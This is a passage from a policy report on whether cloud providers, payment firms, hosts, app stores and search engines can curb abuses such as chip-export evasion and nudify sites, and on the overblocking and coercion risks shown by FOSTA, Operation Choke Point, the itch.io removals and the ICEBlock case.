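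In practice, a data centre that wants American chips now has to find out who owns its larger customers. Identity checks had already begun to return as conditions on chip exports. In January 2026 the Commerce Department relaxed its policy on exporting Nvidia's H200 chips to China, but it required applicants to describe the buyer's know-your-customer procedures for preventing forbidden remote use. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, applicants also had to list any intended cloud customers in China and several other countries. These conditions reach fewer providers than the 2024 proposal would have, but companies that want chips have a strong reason to meet them.

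### The effect on Chinese laboratories, and pending bills

Nobody can have measured the rule's effect yet, since it is less than three weeks old and existing services still have time to apply for licences. The best available indication is a forecast from inside the industry. Unnamed sources in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) say the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects to release major models half as often, with a year or more between them, if it loses overseas access completely. Moonshot would still release models, but with serious delays.

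The outcome depends partly on how many licences Commerce grants and how well it enforces the rule. Quartz (2026) reported questions about whether Chinese AI companies had already obtained Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips without the necessary licences, through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. The opportunity to do so arose after the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce a Biden-era rule on worldwide chip exports. In May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said in guidance that exports to companies with a Chinese parent had needed a licence all along.

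Congress has considered regulating cloud rental more directly. A July 2023 bill would have banned support for remote use of restricted chips by anyone in China or Macau. The House of Representatives later passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. The act would let Commerce control remote access itself, whereas the November rule works through the export and transfer of chips. This power would give future rules a firmer legal basis, especially for chips already abroad. The bill does not appear to have become law. In early December 2026 Congress was also considering stricter chip controls in its annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*.

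### Front companies, resellers and divided jobs

A customer who expects a provider to refuse them can use someone else's name, usually that of a shell company, which exists mainly on paper and hides its real owner. Under the 2024 proposal, five partners who each held 20% of a company would all have fallen below the 25% ownership threshold. The provider would have had to identify them only if it discovered that they had substantial control.

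This trick is harder to use for a very large order. A provider about to sell $139 million of computing power can afford to investigate where the money comes from, and Heim and colleagues suggest that providers commission intelligence reports on risky clients, as banks do. Small accounts don't justify that effort, so a hacker with stolen identity documents would probably get through. Some commenters on Commerce's plans in 2021 objected to the whole idea for this reason.

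Resellers can hide who is using a provider's computing power. What looks like one large customer may be a reseller serving hundreds of small ones, and a small reseller's only client may be a company that the provider would have refused. Commerce admitted in 2024 that it could not estimate the number of foreign resellers, because providers treat that information as confidential. Its proposal did not count American providers' foreign subsidiaries as American providers, although a subsidiary that resold its parent's services might have counted as a foreign reseller. The November rule leaves fewer such gaps, because it continues to apply to chips after later transfers.

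Customers can also divide a job so that no provider sees all of it, just as some bank customers split a cash deposit to stay under the $10,000 reporting limit. If a developer bought a quarter of its 10^26 operations from each of four providers, none would reach even the 50% warning level. Training one model in four places at once is difficult, because the processors need very fast connections. But the developer could instead train for a week with one provider, save the model and continue with the next.

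Measuring the rate of use as well as the total would catch some of these cases. A customer with 100,000 of the example processors performs about 2.4 × 10^25 operations in a week, which is 24% of the threshold, but at that rate would pass 3 × 10^26 in 90 days. A provider could therefore require full checks for any customer who rents enough processors to cross the threshold within a few months.

Providers could also compare their lists of large customers. Competition law may limit what rivals can tell each other, but Egan and Heim note that American authorities have accepted well-designed schemes for sharing information about cyberattacks. Egan and Heim suggest a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest. None of this would help against people who buy resold access to a finished model or run one on their own machines.

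### Cost, lost customers and surveillance

Most commenters in 2021 said identity checks would be a burden. In its later proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security estimated the total cost to American companies at between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide because the Bureau did not know how many companies would have to comply. Its low estimate assumed 25 providers, while its high estimate assumed 1,837 firms, including every telecommunications reseller in the country, most of which probably don't sell cloud services.

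The cost per customer matters more than the total, and it is a good objection to checking everybody but a poor one to checking the largest customers. The Bureau expected each check to take an employee about 20 minutes. If that employee's time costs $60 an hour, the check costs $20, or four months' revenue from a server that rents for $5 a month. A $100,000 investigation would add less than 0.1% to the cost of a training run of 10^26 operations.

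The Bureau refused to exempt small providers because attackers could move to them. But it offered exemptions to providers with a good programme for preventing abuse, and would have let resellers adopt their supplier's identity programme instead of designing their own.

Some industry commenters also warned that foreign customers would move to providers based elsewhere if Commerce could restrict accounts from particular people or countries. Heim and colleagues take this seriously, because customers can rent computing power from almost anywhere, and strict rules in one country would push the riskiest projects into places with less oversight. They recommend international standards, perhaps with access to advanced chips as the reward for joining. The November rule already uses control over chips to reach foreign data centres, so a Chinese company gains less by moving from an American cloud to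 a Malaysian one, though it could still move to a data centre that uses Chinese chips.

The privacy objection is strongest against the 2024 proposal. It would have required providers to record when and from where foreign customers used their accounts, and to keep the records for at least two years after an account closed. It also defined cloud infrastructure broadly enough to include proxy services, which some people use to get around censorship. A journalist in a repressive country might have had to prove her identity to use one. Heim and colleagues report that a committee advising the president on telecommunications heard or made similar criticisms of checks on all foreign customers, namely that they could harm privacy and competitiveness and might do little to prevent cyberattacks.

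Commerce's answer was to require providers to protect the records, for example with encryption, and to limit access to employees who needed it. That would reduce leaks and misuse by staff but not reassure customers who worry about the American government, since helping law enforcement was one of the rule's purposes. European courts have twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States because the arrangements did too little to protect Europeans' privacy.

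Heim and colleagues propose that providers report a customer to the authorities only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. For customers in allied countries, they suggest reporting to the customer's own government, which could then share some information with Washington. Limiting the checks to the few companies that train the largest models would protect privacy even more, because ordinary users would not have to identify themselves. But it would do almost nothing about hackers who rent cheap servers, the problem that prompted the 2021 order.

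## What happens when payment, hosting, search or model-sharing services withdraw?

Losing a supplier does the most damage to a business that can't quickly replace it. In 2011 and 2012, complaints to the card networks crippled the online trade in counterfeit software but mostly pushed sellers of illegal medicines to other banks. Most nudify websites can already collect payment in cryptocurrency, and people who share image models for free don't need a payment firm.

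### Three banks behind most spam

In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced what happens after someone clicks a link in a spam email. They collected almost a billion links between August and October 2010, picked out the sites selling medicines, imitation luxury goods and software, and bought from them to find out which banks took the money. The 76 purchases for which they got bank details went through 13 banks. Weighted by spam volume, three of those banks handled payments for more than 95% of the goods.

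A central business, called an affiliate programme, usually ran the online shops and took the payments, and it paid spammers a commission on sales. Shops in the same programme nearly always used the same bank. The researchers assumed this also held for shops they had not bought from, which let them generalise from a few purchases. Their 95% figure is a share of advertising, and the share of sales could differ.

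Other parts of the trade were concentrated too. One Russian company, NauNet, had registered almost 40% of the web addresses in the spam. But a seller could buy a new address for less than a dollar and rent a new server for as little as $30 a month. Arranging a new merchant account, which lets a business take card payments, took days or weeks. In four more months of purchases, the researchers found only one new bank.

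### When brand owners complained to the card networks

*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) followed 40 affiliate programmes for two years and completed 429 purchases. During that time, brand owners began buying from the same sellers and reporting them to the card networks. The network identified the seller's bank and told it to act or face fines. In nearly all of the about 170 complaints for which the researchers obtained data, the seller's account went out of use within 30 days.

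They then checked what happened the next time somebody tried to buy from a programme that had stopped using an account.

| Next purchase | Medicines, no complaint | Medicines, after complaint | Software, no complaint | Software, after complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Went through a different bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| None succeeded | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |
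| Accounts | 141 | 32 | 44 | 16 |

Complaints made sellers change banks, but medicine sellers were no more likely to stop altogether. Software sellers were about twice as likely to stop, although that estimate is based on only 16 accounts. The table also leaves out accounts that stayed open, so it doesn't show how often complaints closed an account that would otherwise have remained open.

Banks held back part of a risky seller's revenue to cover refunds and fines, so a seller forced to leave its bank could forfeit more than $1 million, even if it found another one.

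McCoy and colleagues think the software campaign worked better because one large manufacturer pursued every programme and then every new account. A bank had little reason to accept a customer who would bring another complaint within weeks. But two programmes kept their accounts just by dropping that manufacturer's products, because nobody else was complaining.

Medicine sellers tried to keep investigators out by asking new customers for identity documents or prescriptions. This also drove away real customers, and one advertiser said only about 10% of his orders were going through. Some sellers disguised their sales as cosmetics or groceries. Software sellers tried PayPal and Bitcoin, apparently without success.

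### What nudify websites depend on

Nudify websites resemble the spam trade in some ways. Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues examined 20 popular sites in *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (2025). All 20 charged for their main features, and the cheapest plans averaged 31 cents per image. Eight sites paid commissions to people who brought in customers. Five sold other businesses access to their image models, so closing one of those five could disable several other sites.

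Two later surveys covered more sites. Lakatos's *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* reports on Indicator's 2025 review of 85 sites. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) covers 181 sites, which together had about 40 million visitors a month.

| Survey | Sites | Technical suppliers | Payment methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibson and colleagues, July 2024 | 20 | Google sign-in on at least 12 | Cryptocurrency on 17, PayPal on 8, cards on 7 |
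| Lakatos, 2025 | 85 | Amazon or Cloudflare on 62, Google sign-in on 53 | Some used Coinbase, PayPal, Mercuryo or Telegram |
| Institute for Strategic Dialogue, March 2026 | 181 | Cloudflare on 104, Vercel on 28 | References to Square on 39, Stripe on 25, cryptocurrency on 24 and PayPal on 20 |

The payment figures in the last row are the least reliable. They come from an automated scan of each site for company names and other signs, which don't prove that those companies processed payments. The scan also missed some cryptocurrency payments. The institute found no evidence that the mainstream payment companies knew about these uses of their services.

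Cloudflare serves more than half of the 181 sites, but another company usually hosts them. Cloudflare delivers their pages quickly and protects them from attacks that try to overwhelm them. A nudify site that lost Cloudflare would be easier to attack and might have to reveal its real host, but it could probably find a replacement. The institute thinks suppliers would need to act together because it expects operators to switch suppliers quickly. Losing Google sign-in would matter less, since customers could create a password.

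There are fewer operators than sites. The institute examined 28 of the busier sites in detail and found at least 12 groups of web addresses with identical icons, a sign of common ownership. A supplier that closed one account could use such signs to find others with the same owner, as an app store could with disguised apps.

### Card payments that turn into cryptocurrency

In 2012 a seller who lost card payments had few good alternatives, but nudify sites have more. On some of the 28 sites, a customer who chose to pay by card paid an intermediary, which passed the money to the site as cryptocurrency. The customer's bank might see only the payment to the intermediary.

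At least four of the 28 sites accepted Telegram Stars, a currency sold through Apple's and Google's app stores. One site with more than a million visitors a month accepted 12 cryptocurrencies. It also recruited people to collect money through their personal accounts on Venmo, Cash App and similar services, and told them they could earn $1,000 to $5,000 a month.

These arrangements make it harder to apply pressure through payments, but they still depend on companies that accept ordinary money. A company that converts card payments into cryptocurrency could refuse to send it to a nudify site's known addresses. The institute found such addresses on 20 of the 181 sites, though some payment services create a new address for every purchase. Apple and Google could press Telegram to stop nudify services from accepting Stars.

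Many sites would probably still lose some customers if they could no longer take card payments. In 2024, four of the 17 sites that took cryptocurrency offered customers discounts of 10–20% for using it, which suggests that customers needed persuading. But five sites accepted only cryptocurrency, so a business can evidently operate without cards.

Nudify sites also face no equivalent of the software manufacturer, which had money, a clear legal claim and a commercial reason to keep making test purchases. A woman in a fake image often doesn't know which site made it. A regulator or a well-funded campaign group would have to do the same work, and keep doing it as the sites changed suppliers.

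### The closure of MrDeepfakes

MrDeepfakes, the best-known website for sharing sexual deepfakes, closed in early May 2025. It had more than 650,000 users. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) quotes the site's explanation that a "critical service provider terminated service permanently" and that the site had lost data it needed to continue. The site did not name the provider.

This is the clearest example of a supplier's withdrawal ending a deepfake site, although the evidence for it is the site's own account. The House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act a week earlier, and journalists were investigating who ran the site. Its operators may have had other reasons not to rebuild it.

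Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro tracked three forums and used each forum's other pornography sections to estimate how much deepfake activity there would have been without the vote and the closure. Actual deepfake activity stayed at or above that estimate for months.

Closing MrDeepfakes, the most famous site, didn't reduce activity on these three sites, but the study can't establish that its users moved to other sites. Posting on one forum had begun to rise before the vote or the closure, and those two events were too close together to separate their effects. The researchers also counted posts instead of following people from one site to another.

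One of the other forums had a larger collection than MrDeepfakes. It had 104,418 posts in its deepfake section alone, while an earlier study counted 48,734 on MrDeepfakes. Service providers would probably have had to withdraw from several sites at about the same time to greatly reduce the supply of these images.

### Civitai bans models of real people

Civitai is a website where people share AI image models. Many are LoRAs, small add-ons trained on a few photographs that let a general image model reproduce a particular person or style. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) describes a "bounty" system through which users could also offer money for content they wanted.

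In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell identified almost 35,000 publicly available models made to imitate real people, most of them on Civitai. People had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since November 2022. Not all of those downloads led to sexual images, but anyone with a model can make unlimited images.

Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, citing pressure from payment processors and new laws, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. 404 Media had already shown repeatedly that people used the site to make nonconsensual sexual images, so the threat to Civitai's income probably mattered more than the publicity. Civitai also lost its mainstream payment processor and turned to cryptocurrency.

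Nobody appears to have published a count of how many of the 35,000 models survived the ban. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports that searching Civitai and Hugging Face, another model-sharing site, for words associated with abusive models returned more than 29,000 results. But the search words included "girl" and "realistic", which would also match many harmless models.

Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, provide better evidence of what happens to banned models. They searched eight model-sharing sites for image models whose descriptions advertised uses that the sites prohibit or restrict, and found 23,947, counting copies separately. On 24 April 2025, a day after Civitai tightened its rules, many such models suddenly moved to CivArchive, which lists models, links to copies held elsewhere and has no published content policy. About 12% of the models were still available through CivArchive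 after their original site banned them.

However, most of these models were for sexual images in general, and only 935 were openly described as imitating real people. The move in April also came before Civitai banned models of real people in May. Wang and colleagues therefore show that banned models can survive, but not how many deepfake models did. The drop from 35,000 to 935 doesn't measure the ban's effect, because the two studies searched in different ways and developers can describe models of real people as something else.

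The ban may still have made deepfakes harder for beginners to make. They can no longer find a model by searching Civitai for a celebrity's name, and they may not know about the archives. The ban is much less of an obstacle to someone who already has a model or can train one from a victim's photographs.

### Removing sites from search results

Search engines can make a site harder to find without closing it. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue estimated how people reached the ten most popular nudify sites between December 2025 and February 2026.

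| Route | Share of 161 million visits |
|---|---|
| Directly, for example by typing the address | 52.5% |
| Unpaid search results | 25% |
| Links on other websites | 16.1% |
| Social media | 3.6% |
| Display advertisements | 2.7% |

If search engines had delisted all ten sites, about a quarter of the sites' visits would have been directly affected. Some of those visitors would have reached the sites another way, but new users probably depend on search more than regular customers do.

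Researchers who searched Google, Yahoo and Bing for "deepnude", "nudify" and "undress app" found links leading to nudify tools in the first 20 results, 404 Media reported. On Bing, the first result for each term was one of the tools.

If a search engine removed only the nudify sites' own addresses, other pages would still lead to them. Patane's *(Don’t) Look at This Photograph* describes how promoters planted documents with buttons leading to nudify services on dozens of university and government websites, including Harvard Business School's. Search engines tend to trust such sites. A search engine would also have to keep finding these pages. There seem to be no published measurements of a nudify site's traffic before and after a search engine removed it.

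### Meta's lawsuit against an advertiser

Advertising platforms can also refuse to run ads for nudify sites. In June 2025 Meta sued a Hong Kong company, Joy Timeline HK, to stop it advertising its CrushAI nudify apps on Facebook and Instagram. Meta also promised to do more against nudify ads in general.

The advertisements continued. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* reports at least 9,156 ads for 11 nudify tools on Meta's platforms from 10 September 2025 until late in the year. Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* puts the total for 2025 at more than 25,000.

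A lawsuit against one company can do little about advertisers who keep changing their names. Patane found 20 Facebook pages advertising ten slightly different web addresses that led to identical-looking sites. The ads used words such as "spicy" instead of "undress", and some sites had code designed to hide them from automated checks. Meta would probably achieve more by verifying new advertisers and visiting their sites as an ordinary user would.

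### The attorneys general and California's law

In August 2025, 47 American attorneys general sent letters asking major search engines to restrict searches for tools that make sexual deepfakes, and major payment companies to stop serving the sellers. The letters created no new legal duty. Seven months later, the institute's survey still found the names of mainstream payment companies on dozens of nudify sites, though it couldn't establish how many of those sites had working accounts.

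California passed a stronger measure in October 2025, Assembly Bill 621, which extends liability to companies that knowingly or recklessly help a deepfake pornography service. If a company receives evidence that it is keeping such a service running and does not stop within 30 days, the law presumes a violation.

Under the California law, a supplier becomes liable mainly by continuing to serve a customer after a well-supported complaint. In *Cox v. Sony*, by contrast, the Supreme Court did not treat continued service after complaints as enough for liability. Web hosts may argue that Section 230 protects them from the California law, but that argument looks weaker for payment firms because moving money is not much like publishing.

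The law could help prosecutors reach sites whose owners are hard to find. San Francisco's city attorney had already sued the operators of 22 nudify services (Mantzarlis, 2026, *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*). The new law also lets him put pressure on their suppliers. But a site that changes supplier every month could in theory keep operating, since each new supplier has 30 days to act after receiving evidence. Prosecutors would need to notify likely replacements in advance, much as the software manufacturer made every new bank expect a complaint.

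### Free tools and unpaid volunteers

Payment pressure works by making a business less profitable. A nudify site has to pay for computing power and often for advertising or commissions, so it may close if it loses enough paying customers. This pressure doesn't work on someone who runs a free image model on their own computer, because they have no customers.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found 5,745 direct links to commercial nudify sites in its sample of posts on X. On the forum 4chan, people more often pointed each other to guides and free software. They also posted photographs of women and asked other users to digitally undress them. Some of those who fulfilled the requests wanted money, but others did it for praise from users who called them "wizards".

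A payment firm can cut off a volunteer who starts selling images through a site such as Patreon, but it cannot stop one who works for free. If a model-sharing site deletes the model the volunteer used, the copy on the volunteer's computer remains.

Payment pressure can still be useful. The 181 commercial sites had about 40 million visitors a month even though free tools were available, probably because uploading a photograph is much easier than installing and running a model. If the commercial sites closed, some customers would learn to use the free tools, but a teenager acting on impulse might not bother.

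## Who is wrongly cut off, and who decides?

People mostly lose lawful services when a company can't remove one bad item and drops the whole customer instead. The company usually makes that decision itself, often after an official or campaign group has complained, and the people affected may never learn who asked for the cutoff. The best-documented cases concern sex work, banking, video games and immigration enforcement, not AI, but they involve the same kinds of companies that governments now want to use against nudify apps and AI-voiced calls.

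### Why blocking gets cruder further from the content

| Intermediary | What it normally sees | The least it can usually cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Social platform | The post and the complaint about it | One image |
| App store | The app and how it behaves in tests | One app |
| Web host | A customer's account and traffic | A whole website |
| Payment firm | The seller, the amount and the type of business | All of a seller's card payments |
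| Phone carrier | The number, the attestation level and the calling pattern | All calls from a number or from another phone company |

Suppose one item in 100 on a website is unlawful. A platform that judged every item correctly would remove only that one. A web host with equally good judgement would have to leave all 100 online or take down 99 lawful items with the unlawful one. False alarms, like those in the earlier app-store example, would take down still more lawful material.

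The more distant companies also have less reason to resist pressure. Posner (2015) noted in *Backpage.com, LLC v. Thomas J. Dart* that Backpage, a classified-advertising site, took in $135 million in 2014, while Visa and Mastercard had combined net revenue of more than $22 billion. The card networks' fees on Backpage's sales were only a small part of that $135 million, so they lost almost nothing by dropping the site and avoided a possibly expensive legal fight.

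Overblocking matters much less when a customer has almost no lawful business. A payment firm that drops a site selling only fake nudes does little harm to anyone else. Overblocking is a bigger problem for photo-editing apps, social networks and general web hosts.

### FOSTA and the websites used by sex workers

In April 2018 the United States enacted FOSTA, the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act. The law made it a federal crime to run an online service with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution, with up to 25 years in prison for aggravated cases. It also narrowed platforms' immunity under Section 230. According to Roll Call's *Advocates for sex workers vindicated in Section 230 debate* (2021), supporters said the law would help law enforcement go after websites commonly used for commercial sex.

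Prosecutors hardly used FOSTA's new criminal offence at first. *Sex Trafficking* (2021), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found only one prosecution by March 2021 and no court award of restitution or damages under the relevant section. Prosecutors told GAO that the law was fairly new and that older laws had worked well. Between 2014 and 2020, they had brought at least 11 cases against people who controlled platforms in the online commercial sex market. Federal authorities had seized Backpage, the largest of these platforms, five days before FOSTA became law.

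The GAO official responsible for the report told Filter that it might be premature to call the law useless after three years. That was fair in 2021, and prosecutors may have used the law more since.

Platforms reacted much faster than prosecutors. Within days of Congress passing FOSTA, Craigslist closed its entire American personals section, saying it could not put its other services at risk. *FOSTA in Legal Context* (2021) concludes that the law's policy outcomes had "far outstripped" its legal effects. It was not until 2023 that a federal appeals court interpreted the new crime narrowly, as covering people who intend to aid or abet prostitution.

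Sex workers say FOSTA harmed them. In 2020 Danielle Blunt and Ariel Wolf published a survey of 98 people who did sex work online, carried out with Hacking//Hustling, a sex workers' group critical of the law. About 72% reported greater economic instability, and about a third reported more violence from clients. The respondents were volunteers, so these shares may not apply to sex workers in general. OCCRP's *Online Sex Trafficking Market Has Evolved Since 2018, GAO Report Reveals* also points out that nobody can separate FOSTA's effects from those of the Backpage seizure the same week.

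GAO found that investigators also had more trouble gathering tips and evidence, because many operators had moved their platforms overseas after the two events. The anti-trafficking law may therefore have helped make some traffickers harder to catch.

### Operation Choke Point and the banks

In 2013 the US Justice Department began Operation Choke Point, an investigation of banks and payment processors that handled money for fraudulent merchants. Officials hoped that cutting merchants off from the banking system would stop the fraud faster than pursuing each one in court. In January 2014 Four Oaks Bank in North Carolina agreed to pay $1.2 million to settle claims that it had ignored signs of fraud among a payment processor's clients.

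That case was a reasonable use of the idea, because the bank had specific warnings about specific customers. The broader complaint was about a list the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a bank regulator, had published of merchants it associated with high-risk activity. The list included sellers of ammunition, pornography and payday loans alongside Ponzi schemes. A cautious banker could easily conclude that the regulator wanted banks to drop all of them, although many were lawful businesses.

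The FDIC withdrew the list in July 2014. Its inspector general later found no evidence that the agency had used the list to target banks, but said the list had given some bank executives the impression that the FDIC discouraged such customers. The Justice Department said in 2017 that the operation was over. There doesn't seem to be a reliable count of the lawful businesses that lost accounts, partly because banks rarely had to explain why they closed an account.

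### Adult games on Steam and itch.io

In July 2025 an Australian campaign group, Collective Shout, asked payment companies to stop serving two online game stores, Steam and itch.io, because they sold games depicting rape, incest and child abuse. Steam soon banned content that might break the rules of its payment processors, card networks or banks, and removed hundreds of games.

Itch.io, which is much smaller, hid everything marked as adult from its search and browsing pages, including free works. It gave creators no warning and said it had to act quickly to protect its ability to take payments for every creator. It began restoring free adult works about a week later.

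Creators then had trouble finding out who had made the decision. Mastercard said that it had not evaluated any game or required restrictions on the stores. Steam's owner, Valve, replied that Mastercard had not spoken to it directly, but that payment processors had cited a Mastercard rule against transactions that could damage its brand. Both statements can be true, because the processors turned Mastercard's vague rule into a threat to the store. This left developers with nobody to appeal to.

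Collective Shout had a serious complaint about some of the games, and a store may decline to sell them. But payment companies could not remove individual games themselves, and itch.io hid all the works without first separating the ones at issue from the rest.

### ICEBlock and Eyes Up

ICEBlock was an iPhone app that let people report sightings of officers from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that represents the app's developer, says it had more than a million users. Apple removed the app on 2 October 2025. Pam Bondi, then attorney general, said, "We reached out to Apple today demanding they remove the ICEBlock app".

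ICEBlock's developer claims in a lawsuit, quoted by Michigan Public (2025), that this was apparently the first time Apple had removed an American app in response to US government demands. Officials said the app endangered ICE agents' lives. AppleInsider's *Safety concerns forced ICEblock removal, Apple tells lawmaker* (2026) reports that Apple also gave safety as its reason.

Apple removed Eyes Up, an app for sharing videos and information about ICE activity, at around the same time. According to Goldman's *The Federal Government Used Jawboning to Censor ICE Transparency Initiatives* (2026), Apple had reviewed and accepted the app in August, but then told the developer that "information" from law enforcement showed the app had broken its rule against "defamatory, discriminatory, or mean-spirited content". That rule is a poor fit for videos of public officials at work.

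The developer of Eyes Up and the founder of a similar Facebook group sued. In April 2026 a federal judge in Illinois found that officials had probably violated the First Amendment. He based this on the timing, the companies' earlier approval of the content, and officials' public boasts that they had got it removed. In November the government agreed to a permanent order against further coercion, according to *VICTORY*, an announcement by FIRE, the free-speech group that brought the case.

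The judge could not make Apple or Facebook restore anything, because private companies can choose what they carry. So the plaintiffs won their case after more than a year, but had no guarantee of getting their services back. ICEBlock's developer has a separate case in Washington, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's entry for it, *Aaron v. Bondi*, showed no ruling by mid-November 2026.

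### When pressure from officials becomes coercion

American officials may criticise an intermediary and urge it to drop a customer, but they may not use threats to make it suppress lawful speech. The dispute over Backpage shows how courts distinguish persuasion from coercion.

In June 2015 Thomas Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, wrote to Visa and Mastercard telling them to "cease and desist" from letting customers buy advertisements on sites like Backpage. He mentioned the federal money-laundering law and asked each company to name an employee he could contact. Within days both had cut off all of Backpage, although adult advertising was only one of its 11 categories. One Visa employee told another that the sheriff's messages "could easily be taken for blackmail".

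Dart had no power to prosecute the card companies under federal law. Posner, writing for the appeals court, held that this didn't matter because a reasonable company could expect Dart to bring in somebody who did. Dart had sued Craigslist over similar advertisements in 2009 and lost. Posner thought Dart was now trying to achieve through the card companies what he had failed to achieve in court. The court ordered Dart to stop threatening the companies.

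Dart was right that Backpage had a serious problem. In 2018 the company pleaded guilty to human trafficking in Texas. But that doesn't justify his method, which also cut off people advertising flats and furniture.

The Supreme Court confirmed the principle in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, alleged that New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, had pressed banks and insurers to stop doing business with it, and had offered to overlook an insurer's unrelated violations if the insurer cooperated. The Court ruled unanimously that these claims, if true, described a First Amendment violation. Free Speech Center quotes Justice Sotomayor as saying that an official "cannot do indirectly what she is barred from doing directly". Vullo could still enforce insurance law against real violations, but not to punish the group's advocacy.

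According to Techdirt, the test is whether someone could reasonably understand the official's conduct, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. The plaintiff must also show that the threat probably caused the removal. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, also decided in 2024, the Supreme Court rejected a case about social media moderation because the plaintiffs had not shown this causal link. The government makes the same argument about ICEBlock, saying Apple had its own reasons to remove it.

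This makes quiet pressure hard to challenge. The Illinois plaintiffs had unusually good evidence because officials had publicly claimed credit. Goldman asks whether the result would have been different if the officials had just thanked the companies.

### What this means for letters about AI apps

San Francisco's city attorney explicitly threatened penalties in his letters about 13 face-swapping apps, but the letters are probably lawful. He can sue over violations of state law, and it is normal to warn a company before suing it. He also named individual apps and explained why he considered them illegal. His position would be weaker if he demanded that the stores remove every face-swapping app, since many people use them for jokes and films.

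The senators' January letter about Grok made a much broader request, asking Apple and Google to remove X as well, which would have affected millions of people who had never made a fake image. That resembles Dart's demand, but three senators can't fine or prosecute anyone on their own. In 2023 a federal appeals court treated Senator Elizabeth Warren's letter to Amazon about a book on COVID-19 as persuasion, partly because she lacked that power. The Grok letter is probably lawful too, though a similar letter from the head of a committee investigating Apple might be a closer case.

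The 47 attorneys general who wrote to search engines and payment firms in 2025 can sue. Their letters are easiest to defend where they concern sellers of nonconsensual sexual deepfakes, because little lawful speech is at stake. If a payment firm responded by dropping every business that sells adult images, it would be overblocking, and it could be hard to prove that the letter caused the firm to do so.

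### The privacy cost of identity checks

Identity checks can also harm people who are not wrongly blocked, because the documents they submit can leak. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that hackers had broken into a customer-service contractor's systems and might have obtained photographs of about 70,000 users' government identity documents. Many of these users had sent the photographs to appeal a decision about their age, so a safeguard against wrongful blocking put them at risk of identity theft.

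The stricter customer checks that the FCC is considering for phone companies could create much larger collections of identity documents. If carriers had to hold documents for 100 million customers, and one in 10,000 was a fraudster, they would hold documents from 9,999 lawful customers for every fraudster, and the fraudsters would be the most likely to supply false ones. It would make more sense to limit document checks to customers who want to place thousands of calls a day.

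Greene (2026), in *EFF Statement on Meta Settlement*, says Meta's August settlement with the states will compromise users' anonymity and expose them to more breaches and government data requests.

Allison and Triolo (2024) explain in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* that the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal for cloud providers would have let the American government order a provider to close a foreign customer's account. They expected other governments to worry about how Washington would make those decisions. Three American companies had about two-thirds of the world cloud market at the time, so a customer who lost access to all three would have had far fewer providers to choose from.

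Identity checks are still useful, because an investigator who traces a scam call to a false name may get no further. But a company can often confirm an identity without keeping a copy of the document. It could record that it checked a passport, when and how, and then delete the image. That would leave much less for a thief to steal, though investigators would lose some evidence.

### Neutral infrastructure or help for victims

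Digital-rights groups want companies like hosts, carriers and payment firms to stay out of decisions about content. Two of these groups, CDT and EFF, filed a brief in the Backpage case with AAN, an association of alternative newspapers (CDT, EFF and AAN, 2015). The best argument for neutrality is that any tool for cutting off a terrible website also works on a lawful one. An official who dislikes an app that tracks immigration officers can use the same pressure as one who dislikes nudify apps. Small publishers and unpopular groups are most at risk, since they can't easily replace a bank or host or pay for a long lawsuit.

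Victims' advocates reply that leaving abuse online also silences people. In 2018 somebody circulated a fake pornographic video of the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub, who later said she had become much more cautious about what she posted. In a 2017 Amnesty International survey of women in eight countries, about a third of those who had suffered online abuse said they had stopped posting their opinions on certain issues. A host that stays neutral between a harassment site and its targets may therefore reduce speech overall.

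Users of the forum Kiwi Farms harassed transgender people and others. In 2022 Cloudflare at first refused to stop protecting the site from cyberattacks, saying that infrastructure companies should not judge content. A few days later it blocked the forum, citing an immediate threat to human life. Cloudflare's chief executive called the decision dangerous for a company in its position.

The case for neutrality is strong for a host or bank that serves many kinds of customer, and for any demand to cut off a customer over a political opinion. It is weak where a site exists mainly to abuse people. The operator of a nudify site won't remove the images if a victim asks, so if the site's suppliers stayed completely neutral, she would have almost nobody to turn to.

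### Which safeguards would have helped?

Acting first at the layer nearest the content would have prevented much of the damage in these cases. Payment firms could have named the games they objected to and given itch.io time to review them. Dart could have complained about individual advertisements. If a platform ignores well-supported complaints, its host or payment firm could then act. When the platform is itself the wrongdoer, as with a nudify site, a prosecutor with good evidence could go to its suppliers almost immediately.

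Advance notice would have helped itch.io's creators, who could have corrected mistaken labels or moved their work. But it would also give a scam caller time to find another carrier. In urgent cases, a company could block first and explain within a day, as long as it actually reviews the decision.

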